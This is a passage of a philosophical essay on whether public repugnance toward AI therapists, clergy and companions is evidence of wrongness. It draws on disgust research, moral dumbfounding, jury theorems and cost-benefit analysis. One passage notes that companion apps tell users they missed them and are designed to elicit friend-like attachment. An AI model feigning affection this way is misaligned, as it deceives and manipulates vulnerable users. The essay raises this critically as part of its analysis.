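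Clark and Fessler (2015) reply in *The Role of Disgust in Norms, and of Norms in Disgust Research* that Nussbaum would rather have the law draw on anger and guilt. But anger also has a terrible record. Many members of angry lynch mobs believed they were avenging a crime. Sympathy's errors are less obvious, as when people send money to one child in a photograph and none to thousands of others. Kumar argues that critics have not shown disgust to be any worse than the other emotions people rely on in moral judgment. If a bad record disqualified an emotion, people would have to make moral judgments without any emotion. Past errors may instead be a reason to check disgust before acting on it.

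That reply is good as far as it goes, but disgust needs more checking than anger does and also makes checking harder. Someone angrily accused of an act can answer that they were elsewhere at the time. A family whose neighbours find them contaminating has no such answer, because the neighbours are not accusing them of an act. Disgust also makes people less willing to sit down with its targets and listen. Clark and Powell's *Defending Disgust* lists inflexibility and insensitivity to context among the standard charges against disgust.

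Nussbaum's argument applies only partly to AI. A chatbot has no body that sweats or decays, so repugnance at an AI judge can hardly be horror at our own animal bodies. Refusing to let software hear confessions doesn't oppress a minority either. But some of the contempt could fall on the people who use these systems. In Eriksson and colleagues' survey, almost everyone called a romance with an AI robot unnatural. People who think so could easily come to see someone in such a romance as pathetic or perverted, and not worth asking about it. A regulator who hears at length from disgusted residents, and never from the clients, risks repeating the mistake that Nussbaum described.

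### The argument from poison and parasites

Daniel Kelly's case against disgust rests on its origins. He argues that disgust combines two defences that evolved separately, one against poisonous food and one against infection. Both err on the side of caution, because an ancestor who refused good food only missed a meal, while eating bad food could be fatal. People also learn much of what disgusts them from those around them, so disgust has spread, with the same bias toward caution, from food and disease to table manners, sexual rules and the boundaries between groups.

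Kelly, in *Selective Debunking Arguments, Folk Psychology, and Empirical Moral Psychology*, concludes that disgust should carry no weight in justifying a moral judgment. Kelly and Nicolae Morar went further in *Against the Yuck Factor* (2014), which holds that disgust "is not fit to do any moral or social work whatsoever". An argument of this kind, which discredits a belief by explaining what caused it, is a debunking argument. Someone who wanted to use it against the residents would have to say something like this:

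1. Disgust evolved to protect people from poison and infection, and it gives many false alarms.
2. People now also feel disgust at breaches of social norms, where it is just as prone to false alarms.
3. So disgust at a practice is not a reliable sign that the practice is wrong.
4. A reaction that is not a reliable sign of wrongness cannot justify calling something wrong.
5. The residents condemn AI therapy because it disgusts them.
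6. So their reaction does not justify their condemnation.

The biology in premise 1 is plausible, and premise 4 is reasonable, though an unreliable reaction might still be a reason to investigate. The evolutionary history of disgust is not enough to support premise 2. Human eyes evolved long before writing, yet people read very well because they were taught to. People also learn what to be disgusted by, so the reliability of their disgust depends largely on what they learned. A child raised among people disgusted by cruelty may develop more reliable disgust than one raised among people disgusted by foreigners.

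Kelly distrusts disgust because it varies so much between cultures, makes people harsher, and leads them to worry about moral taint as though it were contagious. Kelly does not claim that an evolutionary origin is enough to discredit a feeling. These are serious points, but variation shows only that some people's disgust is wrong, and people who argue carefully about ethics also disagree. Disgust that misfires can still be evidence of a wrong, just as a smoke alarm that goes off for burnt toast is still some evidence of a fire, as long as it goes off more often when there is one. Kelly must therefore show that people feel disgust no more often at wrongs than at harmless acts, a much stronger claim than that disgust often misfires.

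Kelly admits to having no general account of what makes a psychological mechanism "problematic", and offers optical illusions as a clear example. Two lines of equal length can look unequal, and people learn to disregard how they look. But people do this only in that sort of case, and they know about the illusion because someone measured the lines. So the comparison supports checking disgust rather than excluding it. Kelly could fairly reply that wrongness can't be measured the way lines can. The closest equivalent is moral argument, and a person who already has a good argument may not need the disgust.

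Premise 5 is the weakest, at least for AI. The surveys that found repugnance toward AI therapists and clergy did not measure disgust. Even if respondents felt disgust, it might not have caused their judgment. *Pollution and Purity in Moral and Political Judgment* separates three possibilities: disgust may follow from a judgment that something is wrong, make a wrong seem worse, or cause the judgment. The debunking argument discredits the residents' judgment only if disgust caused it. If disgust made a wrong seem worse, they should condemn it less strongly, and if disgust followed the judgment, they can keep the judgment without the disgust.

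A critic could instead try to debunk repugnance toward AI by tracing it to films and headlines rather than to poison. Kelly warns that advertisers and politicians now manufacture exaggerated triggers for people's emotions, much as bakers made cheesecake richer than anything in nature. Film robots that smile before they kill may be triggers of this kind. The critic would need evidence that such films cause people to reject AI therapists, and that people who had never seen such films would be content with AI therapists. Pauketat and colleagues found that reading and watching more about AI often predicted people's views, but some of what people read about AI is true.

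### Do people who cannot give a reason have none?

The residents may be in a state psychologists call moral dumbfounding, which means holding stubbornly to a moral judgment while being unable to give reasons for it. Jonathan Haidt, Fredrik Björklund and Scott Murphy reported it in 2000, in a study that became famous although they never published it in a journal. They told people about Julie and Mark, adult siblings who have sex once on holiday. The pair use two kinds of contraception, keep it secret, enjoy it, and feel closer afterwards. At first, 20% of participants said this was OK. An interviewer then answered each objection, pointing out, for example, that no child could result and that nobody was hurt. By the end, 32% said it was OK, and many of the rest said that they couldn't explain it but just knew it was wrong.

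Haidt concluded that an immediate feeling of revulsion produces the moral judgment and that people look for reasons afterwards. If so, residents who keep finding new faults in the AI therapist are only justifying a revulsion they already felt.

Edward Royzman, who later linked opposition to GM food with creepiness, thought the participants had good reasons and that the interviewer had ruled them out. In *The curious tale of Julie and Mark* (2015), Royzman, Kim and Leeman asked people how far they believed the story. Most accepted that the siblings would keep their secret, but not that sex would leave their relationship unharmed. Participants kept doubting this even while they showed all the signs of dumbfounding. They may have stopped voicing the doubt because the interviewer had already rejected it and insisting would have been rude. Some also objected on grounds other than harm, such as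 that people should not have sex with relatives. When the researchers accounted for participants' beliefs and principles, the estimated rate of dumbfounding fell to about zero.

People who accept that nobody was hurt can still have a reason to judge an act wrong, which is that it risked harm. *A reason-based explanation for moral dumbfounding* (Stanley, Yin and Sinnott-Armstrong, 2019) compares Julie and Mark with a drunk driver who gets home safely but was still wrong to take the risk. In the first experiment, 238 people read a milder version of the story, about first cousins. The more likely they thought it was that harm could have resulted, the more wrong they judged the act (a correlation of 0.64). In a later experiment, people who had just thought about what might have gone wrong judged such acts more severely.

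In a second group from the same research, however, wrongness correlated more strongly with disgust (0.80) than with perceived risk (0.61). As with GM food, these figures can't show which came first, and revulsion may have made people overestimate the danger. The experiment with reminders shows that people respond to the thought of harm when someone draws their attention to it, but not that they were already thinking of it.

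Other research suggests that people can have a reason without being able to state it. *Moral Dumbfounding* describes an experiment in which Haidt and Björklund kept people's minds busy with another task. More of them became dumbfounded, meaning they held to a judgment they couldn't justify, but their judgments and their willingness to be persuaded stayed the same. People under strain in a public hearing may well have the same trouble stating their reasons.

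All this supports Midgley more than Kass. Incest was one of Kass's examples of a horror that no argument can match. If people condemn it largely because they expect it to wreck families, their horror rests on a reason that anyone can state and check. The same may be true of the residents. When they say that AI therapy is "just wrong", some may doubt that clients will still be well in ten years, which the trials could not have measured. Others may hold a principle they don't expect an official to take seriously. A hearing that allows only evidence of harm would leave them as speechless as Haidt's participants, and officials might wrongly conclude that they have no reasons.

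### What repugnance at AI might be noticing

It is easy to think of possible reasons for repugnance at AI therapists, clergy and companions. One is deception. A companion app tells its user that it missed them, though most people would say that it didn't. Users may know this and still respond as they would to a friend, because the app's makers designed it to have that effect. This fits Kumar's account of disgust, since people who get used to insincere affection may come to doubt sincere affection. A legislature could address part of the problem by banning such claims rather than the apps.

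People may also be noticing that nobody answers for what the machine says. A human therapist who does harm can lose a licence, be sued and feel remorse. The law can partly close this gap by making the company that runs an AI therapist pay damages, but nothing replaces the remorse. Its absence may matter most for clergy. Good Faith Media's *More than Labor Replacement, AI Is Working to Make Being Human Obsolete*, an opinion piece, says that "moral courage requires awareness, emotion, and personal risk". A minister who urges a worshipper to report a corrupt employer usually knows what people can lose by doing so, while a program that gives the same advice has nothing to lose itself.

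The objection that is hardest to answer is that AI offers care without caring about the person who receives it. Suppose an old man learns that his son had secretly been paying the friend who visited him every week. The visits were still pleasant, but he has lost something, because he thought he mattered to his visitor. An AI therapist's client may be in a similar position. Human therapists are paid too, but their clients know this, and a paid therapist can still come to care about a client, who can often sense whether the therapist does. Better results would not answer this objection. But it depends on the AI having no concern for anyone, and philosophers disagree about whether a future system could have some.

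People can be outraged about one thing while complaining about another. *The Technology of Outrage* (Bridewell, Bello and Bringsjord, 2024) argues that heated disputes about biased algorithms often hide deeper worries about personhood and dehumanization. Suppose a company corrects the bias in a system that screens job applicants, and the applicants are as angry as before. They may be unreasonable, or they may have minded all along that no person looked at their application, and complained about bias because it was the only complaint the company recognised.

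Other features may set off repugnance without giving any reason for it. Novelty is one, since everything was new once. Unnaturalness, which Eriksson and colleagues found strongly predicts disapproval, can sometimes point to a reason. Midgley pointed out that most people would understand, and share, the objection that it is unnatural to raise children without attachment to anyone in particular. Here "unnatural" refers to a need that all children have. Someone who calls AI therapy unnatural may likewise mean that distressed people need human company. If they cannot name such a need, they probably mean only that AI therapy is unfamiliar.

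Reversing which practice came first can help separate reasons for repugnance from its triggers. A friend asked Kass whether, if humans had always reproduced asexually and someone now invented sex, people would have to defend asexual reproduction because it was natural. Kass answered that human life without sex was impossible. A similar reversal is easy to imagine for therapy. If people had always confided in discreet machines, many would be appalled by a company's proposal to replace them with human strangers who charge by the hour, have their own problems, remember everything and sometimes fall in love with a client. Much of that reaction would come from novelty, so some of the real repugnance at AI therapists probably does too. But someone in the imaginary world could also point out that the strangers, unlike the machines, might care what happened to their clients, and that consideration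 holds whichever practice came first.

### Could it be reasonable to refuse at any price?

Even if the residents are right that AI therapy lacks something important, it does not follow that the state should forbid it no matter how many people it helps. Oldemburgo de Mello (2026) takes up this further claim in her August essay, *Some Things Are Not Negotiable. Is AI One of Them?* According to Michael Inzlicht's introduction, she grants that absolute moral opposition to AI could be reasonable, then asks whether it is, given what people know about AI and about how moralization works.

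Many respected moral theories contain rules that no benefit can override, such as a rule against torturing the innocent, so rejecting AI regardless of its benefits is not a sign of confusion. But such a rule must rest on a feature present in every case it forbids. Deception and lack of accountability don't qualify, because a company could be open about its product and a legislature could make somebody liable. The absence of a carer comes closer, but it is no reason to reject AI artists or file clerks.

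Repugnance is also a poor guide to how much something matters. When a hospital has one ventilator and two patients who need it, most doctors feel that something terrible is happening as they choose. They are right about the loss, but they still have to choose, and the feeling doesn't show them whether the alternative is worse. Residents who recoil from AI therapy may also be right about what a client misses, while thinking very little about the person who waits eight months and gets no therapy at all. Absolutists can reply that their rule forbids offering false care even to someone who has no other care. They would then have to justify the rule to clients who know exactly what the machine is and want it anyway.

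### If there are no moral truths to track

So far the dispute has assumed, as moral realists do, that AI therapy is either wrong or not, regardless of how anyone feels about it, and that repugnance may or may not indicate which. The Scottish philosopher David Hume disagreed with this view of morality. In a passage that Royzman and colleagues quote, he held that a person who calls an action vicious means only that contemplating it gives them a certain feeling.

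If something like this is true, debunking arguments lose much of their force, because there are no independent moral facts for a feeling to miss. People like sugar because liking it helped their ancestors survive, and this doesn't make the liking mistaken. They may still have reason to resist it, since they also want healthy teeth. The residents also have attitudes besides repugnance. They want sick people to get treatment, and would be embarrassed to learn that they had got their view from a television series. Philosophers who think morality depends on attitudes therefore usually give authority to the attitudes a person would keep after learning the facts and resolving such conflicts.

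Error theorists such as J. L. Mackie hold the more radical view that all moral claims are false. The claim that AI therapy is wrong would then be false, but so would the claim that it is wrong to leave people on a waiting list, so the company could not use the theory against the residents alone. Kelly doubts that such sweeping arguments work and keeps the case against disgust separate from them.

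For most purposes the regulator doesn't need to resolve this dispute. Whether it wants to know what is really wrong or what residents would condemn on reflection, it has to explain to them how the system works, hear their reasons and see how much of their repugnance remains. The dispute matters if informed residents still condemn AI therapy after long reflection. A realist must allow that they could all be mistaken. If morality depends on attitudes, they cannot be mistaken in that way, but neither can clients who have reflected just as carefully and want the service. No further moral fact would then settle their disagreement, so the regulator would need another basis for deciding whose view should prevail.

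## How strong is the evidence when many people share the reaction?

If repugnance tracks wrongness to some degree, the regulator must decide how far to change its mind on learning that most residents recoil from AI therapy. That depends on how often people recoil from things that are not wrong, and on whether these thousands of residents formed their reactions independently.

### What one reaction is worth

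Bayes' rule is the standard way to update a probability on new evidence. The odds that a claim is true after the evidence equal the odds before it, multiplied by how many times more likely the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false.

In an example with invented numbers, the regulator thinks, before hearing from anyone, that there is a 20% chance that AI therapy is wrong. It also thinks that mass revulsion is 70% likely if the practice is wrong and 50% likely if it is not. Out of 100 such new practices, 20 would be wrong, and people would recoil from 14 of them. People would also recoil from 40 of the 80 that are not wrong. So 14 of the 54 practices that people recoil from would be wrong, and the regulator should raise its estimate from 20% to about 26%.

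If people recoil from only 10% of the practices that are not wrong, they still recoil from 14 wrong ones but from only eight others. The probability that a practice they recoil from is wrong then rises to 14 in 22, or about 64%. Better detection would help much less. If people recoiled from every wrong practice but also from half of the rest, the probability would reach only 33%.

Nobody has measured the false alarm rate of repugnance, and it is hard to see how anyone could without first settling which practices were harmless. Most people today would call the horror at test-tube babies a false alarm, but Kass would disagree. The rate also depends on what the regulator compares AI therapy with. Hardly anyone recoiled from zips or tinned peas, so false alarms are rare among all new products, but they are much more common among new ways of conceiving children or caring for the sick. The regulator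 should use the narrower group because AI therapy belongs in it, but its starting figure of 20% must then come from that group too.

In Friis and Riley's survey, people considered automation morally repugnant in about 12% of occupations. This puts a rough upper limit on how often people object to harmless uses of AI in general. If automation would be harmless in 80% of occupations, people would object to at most 12 of every 80 harmless cases, or 15%. So the public does not object to AI indiscriminately. But the rate would reach 15% only if every objection were mistaken, and then people would also have failed to object to any of the harmful uses. An opinion survey can't show whether that is so.

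### A thousand judges, or five?

One resident's revulsion may prove little, but in the regulator's case a majority of residents share it. The French mathematician Condorcet's jury theorem, published in 1785, explains why that could matter. Suppose a group votes on a question with two possible answers, one of them correct. If each member is right more than half the time, and their errors are independent, then a majority vote is more reliable than any one member, and becomes almost infallible as the group grows. Dietrich and Spiekermann, in *Jury Theorems*, call the existence of an objectively correct answer the theorem's main metaphysical assumption, so the theorem is no use to someone who thinks the residents' question has no correct answer.

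If each judge is right 55% of the time, a majority of 101 judges is right about 84% of the time, and a majority of 1,001 about 99.9% of the time. A regulator who was 20% sure that AI therapy was wrong, and then learned that most of 1,001 such judges condemned it, should become more than 99% sure.

But the errors have to be independent, meaning that one judge's mistake must not make another's more likely. Independent judges may still agree often, because they are all looking at the same thing. Residents' reactions to AI are not independent in this sense. Residents have seen the same films and headlines. They also share a biology, so if disgust errs on the side of caution, it tends to do so in everyone. And people pick up moral reactions from each other. Once condemning AI therapy is seen as decent, some will join in to avoid seeming callous, while those who privately disagree keep quiet.

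Even a little of this does great damage. Suppose the correlation between any two judges is 0.2. That sounds small: if one judge is wrong, the chance that another is wrong rises from 45% to 56%. A standard formula gives the number of independent judges to whom a correlated group is equivalent. For *n* judges with correlation *r*, it is

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*).

For 1,001 judges this is 1,001 divided by 201, or about five. A majority of five independent judges is right about 59% of the time. This only approximates how often a majority of the 1,001 would be right, because the formula matches how much the vote would vary, but it is close enough to show the problem. At 59%, the regulator's estimate rises from 20% to only about 27%, almost the same as in the first example. Asking more people would not help, because with this correlation even a million judges are equivalent to no more than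 five independent ones.

The size of a majority can show that a common influence is affecting people's judgments. If AI therapy were wrong and 1,001 independent judges were each right 55% of the time, about 550 of them would condemn it, and 800 would be extremely unlikely. So when 80% of residents condemn it, either they are much better judges than that or something is influencing many of them at once. That influence may be the wrongness of the practice or something else, such as a television series.

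Pivato (2017), in *Epistemic democracy with correlated voters*, proved that a large population can still find the correct answer when voters' judgements are correlated, provided that the voting rule is suitable and the average correlation between voters becomes small as the population grows. If people copied only their neighbours, for example, each town might err in its own direction, and the towns' errors would largely cancel out. But a film watched by the whole country could mislead every town in the same direction, and those errors would not cancel out.

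Informing the residents could make their judgments better but less independent. In an earlier paper, also called *Jury Theorems*, Dietrich and Spiekermann (2016) argue that voters' competence and independence are in fundamental tension. For instance, residents who read up on AI therapy may well judge it better, but if they all read the same two trial reports, they will share any mistakes in those reports.

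Condorcet's theorem also works in reverse. When each judge is more likely to be wrong than right, adding judges makes a correct majority less likely. If each judge is right only 45% of the time, a majority of 1,001 independent judges is right less than once in a thousand votes. Americans' near-unanimous disapproval of interracial marriage in 1958 shows that a whole public can be more likely to be wrong than right on a moral question. The regulator cannot use the theorem to determine whether this is true of the residents.

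Agreement is stronger evidence when it comes from people who had little chance to influence each other and whose biases probably differ, which can help a regulator decide whom to ask. If therapists, former clients, Catholic nuns and Japanese engineers all find the same thing wrong with AI therapy, agreement among a few hundred of them may be better evidence than agreement among a million people who share a news feed.

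### Can a bad smell make people condemn?

If feelings unrelated to a practice can make people condemn it, the regulator has reason to fear a high false alarm rate. Critics of repugnance once had seemingly striking evidence that this happens. In an experiment published in 2005, psychologists hypnotised people to feel a pang of disgust at an ordinary word, either "take" or "often". The participants then judged misdeeds more harshly when the description contained their word. In later studies, people judged more harshly after smelling a novelty "fart spray" and, if they paid close attention to their own bodies, after working at a filthy desk or watching a man search a revolting toilet in the film *Trainspotting*. Psychologists call this incidental disgust, because its source is unrelated to the act people are judging.

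Landy and Goodwin (2015), in *Does Incidental Disgust Amplify Moral Judgment?*, collected every experiment they could find on this question, published or not, and combined the results of 50. On average, disgusted participants' moral judgments were harsher by 0.11 standard deviations. At that size, a randomly chosen disgusted participant would be harsher than a randomly chosen other participant about 53% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

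Even this may be an overestimate. The average was 0.17 in published studies and 0.03 in unpublished ones, which suggests that researchers who found no effect often did not publish their results. When Landy and Goodwin used a statistical method to fill in the studies that seemed to be missing, the effect vanished (−0.01). They also pointed out that a student made to sit at a greasy desk may be annoyed with the experimenter, and that this annoyance, rather than disgust, could make the student judge more harshly.

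The effect did look larger when researchers used tastes and smells. The most impressive result came from Eskine, Kacinik and Prinz, who in 2011 gave 57 people a bitter herbal drink, fruit punch or water before they judged six acts, including a man eating his dead dog and a politician taking bribes. Those given the bitter drink judged the acts more harshly than the others did, by more than a standard deviation.

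*Reexamining the effect of gustatory disgust on moral judgment* (Ghelfi, Christopherson and colleagues, 2020) reports 11 repeats of this experiment at universities in the United States and Europe, with a total of 1,137 people. The bitter drink did disgust people, scoring 5.8 out of 7 for disgustingness. But on a scale of wrongness from 0 to 100, the bitter group averaged 70.7, the water group 68.9 and the fruit punch group 71.3. In one analysis the bitter group was significantly harsher than the water group, but the punch group was at least as harsh as the bitter group, so disgust is a poor explanation for the difference.

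A newer review, Salvo, Ottaviani and Mancini (2025), *Bidirectional interplay of disgust and morality*, instead puts the effect of temporary disgust at 0.30 standard deviations, which would be large enough to matter. However, it included only peer-reviewed publications, and Landy and Goodwin had found the inflated results in published work. It also included the original bitter-drink experiment but not the much larger replication. The results varied enormously between studies, which Vicario (2025), in *Disgust and moral judgment*, takes as a reason not to generalise from the average. Small positive findings keep appearing. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scents of right and wrong*, had 36 Chinese students judge misdeeds while smelling fish, strawberry or plain water. The students condemned cruelty more strongly when smelling fish than when smelling strawberry, but not acts like drinking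 urine, for which most theories of moral disgust would predict the larger effect. For now the large replication deserves the most weight, and incidental disgust probably has little or no effect.

Acts with nothing wrong with them matter more to the regulator, because condemning one would be a false alarm. Landy and Goodwin found a slightly larger effect for such acts (0.21), but from only 13 experiments. *Incidental disgust does not cause moral condemnation of neutral actions* reports two later experiments, with 87 and 510 people, that did not support that finding.

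This weakens a popular argument against trusting repugnance, which is that people's moral reactions depend heavily on passing smells. The argument was already weak against a reaction shared by a whole state, because a bad smell affects only the people in the room. But the argument's failure doesn't show that repugnance is accurate, because a reaction can be stable across circumstances and still be wrong.

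These experiments also do not rule out distortion by disgust at the thing people are judging. In *People who seem disgusting seem more immoral*, Laurent and Li (2024) described a man named John who either shoplifted or masturbated in a shop's toilet stall. Some participants also read that he liked to snack on dead skin from his feet, others that he snacked on crisps. The first group rated his character worse, at 4.6 against 3.7 on a seven-point scale of immorality, though they did not judge what he did in the shop significantly more wrong. His eating habits were irrelevant to his morals, but the disgust was still a reaction to John himself. Disgust at people who confide in machines could likewise make them seem more immoral, and this should worry the regulator more than disgust from an unrelated source, such as a bad smell in the hearing room.

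People who are easily disgusted tend to make harsher moral judgments. Donner, Azaad and colleagues (2023), in *Specificity Versus Generality*, combined data on more than 72,000 people and found a correlation of 0.23, so disgust sensitivity accounts for about 5% of the differences between people in moral severity. Landy and Goodwin suggest that moral strictness could instead make people more easily disgusted. Other people's poor hygiene causes much of the disgust in daily life, and someone strict will notice more of it.

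### Old reactions to new problems

Joshua Greene, an American psychologist and philosopher, offers a different reason to expect false alarms about AI. In *Beyond Point-and-Shoot Morality* (2014), Greene compares the moral mind to a camera, with gut reactions as the automatic settings and deliberate reasoning as the manual mode. Gut reactions are fast and usually good, but only in situations for which natural selection, culture or personal experience has tuned them. For example, a driver's reflex to brake hard in emergencies may work well for twenty years and then fail on an icy road. Greene says it would take a "cognitive miracle" for gut reactions to work well on a problem with which people have had no such experience, so people should rely more on deliberate reasoning when a problem is unfamiliar.

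AI therapy looks like ice, where people have no reliable sense of danger. No one's ancestors had to deal with a fluent, patient speaker that has no body and talks to a million people at once. If Greene is right, residents might be almost as likely to recoil from AI therapy if it were harmless as if it were wrong, so the regulator's estimate should stay near 20%. It should also stay there if the residents were content, because their sense of safety would be unreliable too.

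The main difficulty in applying Greene's rule is deciding which problems are unfamiliar. AI therapy is new if it is described as software that talks, but if it is described as paid sympathy from someone who may not mean it, people have had thousands of years to learn what is wrong with it. The rule gives opposite advice under the two descriptions. The regulator can still make some use of it by testing what residents are reacting to. If they recoil less once they hear that the system never pretends to have feelings, they were probably reacting to insincerity, which their instincts have had plenty of practice judging. If they recoil just as much, the reaction deserves less trust.

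Reasoning also has no track record on new problems. A regulator who ignores the residents' feelings and weighs clients' recovery against the loss of human company must still decide how much human company matters, and may have little to go on except a feeling.

### Would less be better?

People also recoil from some changes only because they are changes. Bostrom and Ord (2006) devised a check for this status quo bias in *The Reversal Test*, using the example of a safe and affordable way to raise human intelligence by genetic engineering. Someone who says that higher intelligence would be bad overall should consider whether lower intelligence would be good. If they think that would be bad too, they are claiming that human intelligence happens to be at about the best possible level. That would be quite a coincidence, so Bostrom and Ord think the person owes a reason for believing it.

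Suppose software already conducts one therapy session in ten in some state, and residents object to letting the share rise to one in five. The regulator could ask whether they would like it to fall to one in twenty. If they say no, because people would lose help they rely on, they need to explain why one in ten is the right amount. They might answer that one client in ten prefers a machine, and that any increase would push machines on people who don't. The test only identifies who needs to give an explanation, and Bostrom and Ord accept that people can often give a good one.

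Bostrom and Ord have a second version of their test for people who oppose change in either direction because change itself is disruptive. To adapt it to this case, we might imagine that half of the state's human therapists retire at once, and residents reluctantly accept AI therapists to keep the waiting lists from growing. Ten years later, enough new therapists have trained to replace those who left. If residents would now rather keep the AI service as well, and have shorter waits than before the retirements, they apparently think the extra help is worth having, which is a reason to want it today, without any retirements. However, they may just have got used to the AI service.

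The main objection is that the test suits only quantities whose best level depends on results. The residents who would ban AI therapy want none of it, rather than the present amount. Similarly, someone who opposes bribing judges doesn't need to explain why the best number of bribes is zero, because zero follows from a rule rather than from an estimate of the best level. Absolute opponents of AI therapy therefore pass the test easily. Yet they could still be attached to the status quo, since until a few years ago there was almost no therapy by machine anywhere. The regulator would learn more by asking them how they would feel if therapy by machine had come first.

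## If repugnance is weak evidence, may a government still act on it?

Suppose the regulator decides that the residents' repugnance raises the probability that AI therapy is wrong only from 20% to 27%. That would hardly justify taking the service away from people who want it. But the residents are citizens, and they are still distressed. The regulator can count their distress as a harm without deciding whether they are right, and a legislature might ban AI therapy simply because most voters want it to.

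### What would people pay to stop it?

American government agencies must estimate the costs and benefits of their major rules, in money where they can. They usually value a benefit by how much people would pay for it. For example, if people would each pay $90 to avoid a 1 in 100,000 risk of death, agencies would value preventing one death at about $9 million. Agencies have traditionally left out people's preferences about what happens to others. In *Ethical Choices Inside Regulatory Cost-Benefit Analysis*, Rowell (2021) considers this a serious fault.

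Posner and Sunstein (2017), in *Moral Commitments in Cost-Benefit Analysis*, argue that agencies should include many of these preferences. They imagine a man, Sam, who suffers when he hears that fishing nets have killed dolphins. They count this as a loss to Sam, best measured by what he would pay to prevent the deaths. The harm to the dolphins is separate, and would be just as bad if nobody cared about them. So Posner and Sunstein do not treat what people would pay as a measure of what is right.

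Agencies have occasionally reasoned this way. When the US Justice Department wrote rules to make buildings more accessible to disabled people, it calculated how much the public would have to value each requirement for the benefits to match the costs. The answer was between 2 and 7 cents per American per year.

Suppose that 10 million residents object to AI therapy and would each pay $20 a year to prevent it, while 2 million clients would each gain $150 a year from it. The objections total $200 million and the gains $300 million, so the regulator should allow the service. If each objector would pay more than $30, the objections would exceed the gains and the regulator should ban it.

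A survey could easily be wrong by more than $10. Posner and Sunstein give one reason. The average American might say they would pay $5 a year to protect fish in the Atlantic, which adds up to over $1 billion. But people might say the same about a thousand other causes, and few households have $5,000 a year to spend on them all. Likewise, residents who offer $40 to stop AI therapy may not have considered that they might also want to stop AI clergy, AI judges and GM wheat.

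Posner and Sunstein would also ignore any payment based on a factual mistake. If people want labels on GM food only because they wrongly think it is poisonous, the government should correct them and leave their demand out of the calculation. Suppose four in ten objectors to AI therapy are wrong about how it affects clients and would drop their objection if they knew the facts. Even at $40 each, the remaining 6 million objections come to only $240 million, and the regulator should allow the service again.

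They also would not count someone who would pay to uphold a principle but would not suffer if others violated it, though they suspect that such people are unusual. They may be right when the issue is dolphins caught in nets, but a resident can be certain that AI therapy is wrong and rarely think about it. A survey that measures only willingness to pay would record this resident's conviction as distress.

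### Preferences about other people's lives

This method could let a large majority override the freedom of a small minority. In 1958, only 4% of Americans approved of marriage between black and white people. If tens of millions of opponents had each been willing to pay a dollar or two to prevent these marriages, their total would have exceeded whatever the few couples could afford. Posner and Sunstein would exclude moral commitments that conflict with the Constitution or with statutes. But many states still banned these marriages in 1958, and the Supreme Court did not strike the bans down until 1967, so an agency that followed the law of the time would have counted the prejudice.

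The economist John Harsanyi, a utilitarian, thought people should act to satisfy everyone's preferences as fully as possible, but he excluded some preferences for a moral reason. He argued that goodwill toward other people is the basis for caring about their preferences, and that goodwill toward one person cannot oblige anyone to help that person hurt another out of malice. He therefore left out sadism, envy, resentment and malice, however strongly people felt them. He also counted only the preferences people would have if they knew the facts and reasoned carefully.

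Robert Goodin, a political philosopher, proposed that governments should "launder" citizens' preferences, filtering out objectionable ones before adding up the rest. The more usual safeguard is to count every preference and then let individual rights block the worst results. Goodin thought this came too late, because a state that weighs citizens' contempt for their neighbours has already insulted those neighbours, even if it never acts on the contempt. He also argued that people may do better under mutual tolerance. A resident who wants to stop others confiding in machines may also eat meat, drink, or raise children in a strict religion, which some neighbours would like to stop. Most people would probably prefer that the government ignore all such wishes, including their own.

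Most objectors to AI therapy seem to wish the clients well, so Harsanyi's exclusion would leave them in the calculation and remove those who despise people who talk to machines. But an agency would struggle to tell the two groups apart, because $40 could reflect either concern or contempt. It could avoid judging motives by excluding every preference about other people's lives, but then it would also have to ignore Sam. That loss might be acceptable, since the clients' own interests would still count, as the dolphins' would.

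### People who refuse to name a price

The method works worst for people with protected values. When asked how much money they would accept to tolerate AI therapy, many will say that no sum is enough. Some think it would be shameful even to name a figure, as a parent would if a stranger offered to buy their child. Others think they have no right to drop their objection for money, because if AI therapy wrongs the clients, paying someone else does not remedy that.

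An agency could instead ask how much the residents would pay for a ban. The answer is always finite, because nobody can pay more than they have. But this question assumes the company is entitled to offer the service unless the residents pay it not to, while the first question assumes the residents are entitled to a ban unless the company pays them to give it up. Economists cannot choose between the questions without deciding who has the right, which is what the residents and the company disagree about.

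Some residents will refuse to answer the second question too. Survey researchers often treat these refusals as protests and drop them, or record them as zero. Recording them as zero can give the strongest objectors less influence than they would have had if they objected mildly enough to name a price. Suppose the 10 million objectors would pay $32 each, for a total of $320 million, which supports a ban. If the million who feel most strongly refuse to name a price and the agency records them as zero, the total falls to $288 million and the ban fails.

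The agency could break the deadlock by assigning them a typical figure, which would at least stop their refusal from counting against them. But it would still misrepresent them by recording how upset they are, when they are claiming to know what the law should be. *Virtue Analysis*, a reply to Sunstein in the *California Law Review*, makes a similar but broader complaint. It grants that cost-benefit analysis can prevent arbitrary rules, but calls it "a cold tool" with little room for the values people bring to public debates about risk.

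Goodin noticed that people also express different preferences in different roles. Anthropologists in Thailand found that villagers gave more weight to the community's needs when they voted on public works after a village meeting than when they said beforehand how they would vote. A resident who would pay nothing as a consumer to stop AI therapy might still vote against it as a citizen. So perhaps the regulator should ask whether residents have the authority to act on their repugnance, instead of what it is worth.

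### May a society enforce its morality?

In 1957 a British government committee recommended that sex between consenting men in private should no longer be a crime, because private morality was not the law's business. Patrick Devlin, a senior judge, disagreed in a 1959 lecture, *The Enforcement of Morals*. He argued that a society is held together partly by shared ideas of right and wrong, and falls apart without them. He reasoned that since a society may use the law to protect itself from treason, it may also use the law to protect its morality.

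Devlin thought that justifying a ban took more than a majority's dislike of a practice. For him, the signs that a practice had gone beyond what society could tolerate were "intolerance, indignation and disgust" among ordinary reasonable people. He suggested imagining a jury, because society's moral judgment should be something any twelve people chosen at random could be expected to agree on unanimously after discussion.

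Devlin's test is demanding. If 80% of residents condemn AI therapy, the chance that twelve random residents all condemn it is 0.8 to the twelfth power, or about 7%. For an even chance of unanimity, about 94% would have to condemn it. Discussion would change some people's minds in either direction, but a practice with a substantial minority of supporters would usually survive. Interracial marriage in 1958 would have had about an even chance of being condemned by such a jury. The test therefore gives more protection to new practices that divide the public than to people whom almost everyone despises.

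Devlin also wanted the law to allow as much freedom as society could tolerate. He warned legislators in *The Enforcement of Morals* that a seemingly arbitrary law loses respect once "the wave of moral indignation" behind it has passed. A state that banned AI therapists but let companies sell AI friends to the same lonely people would risk this loss of respect.

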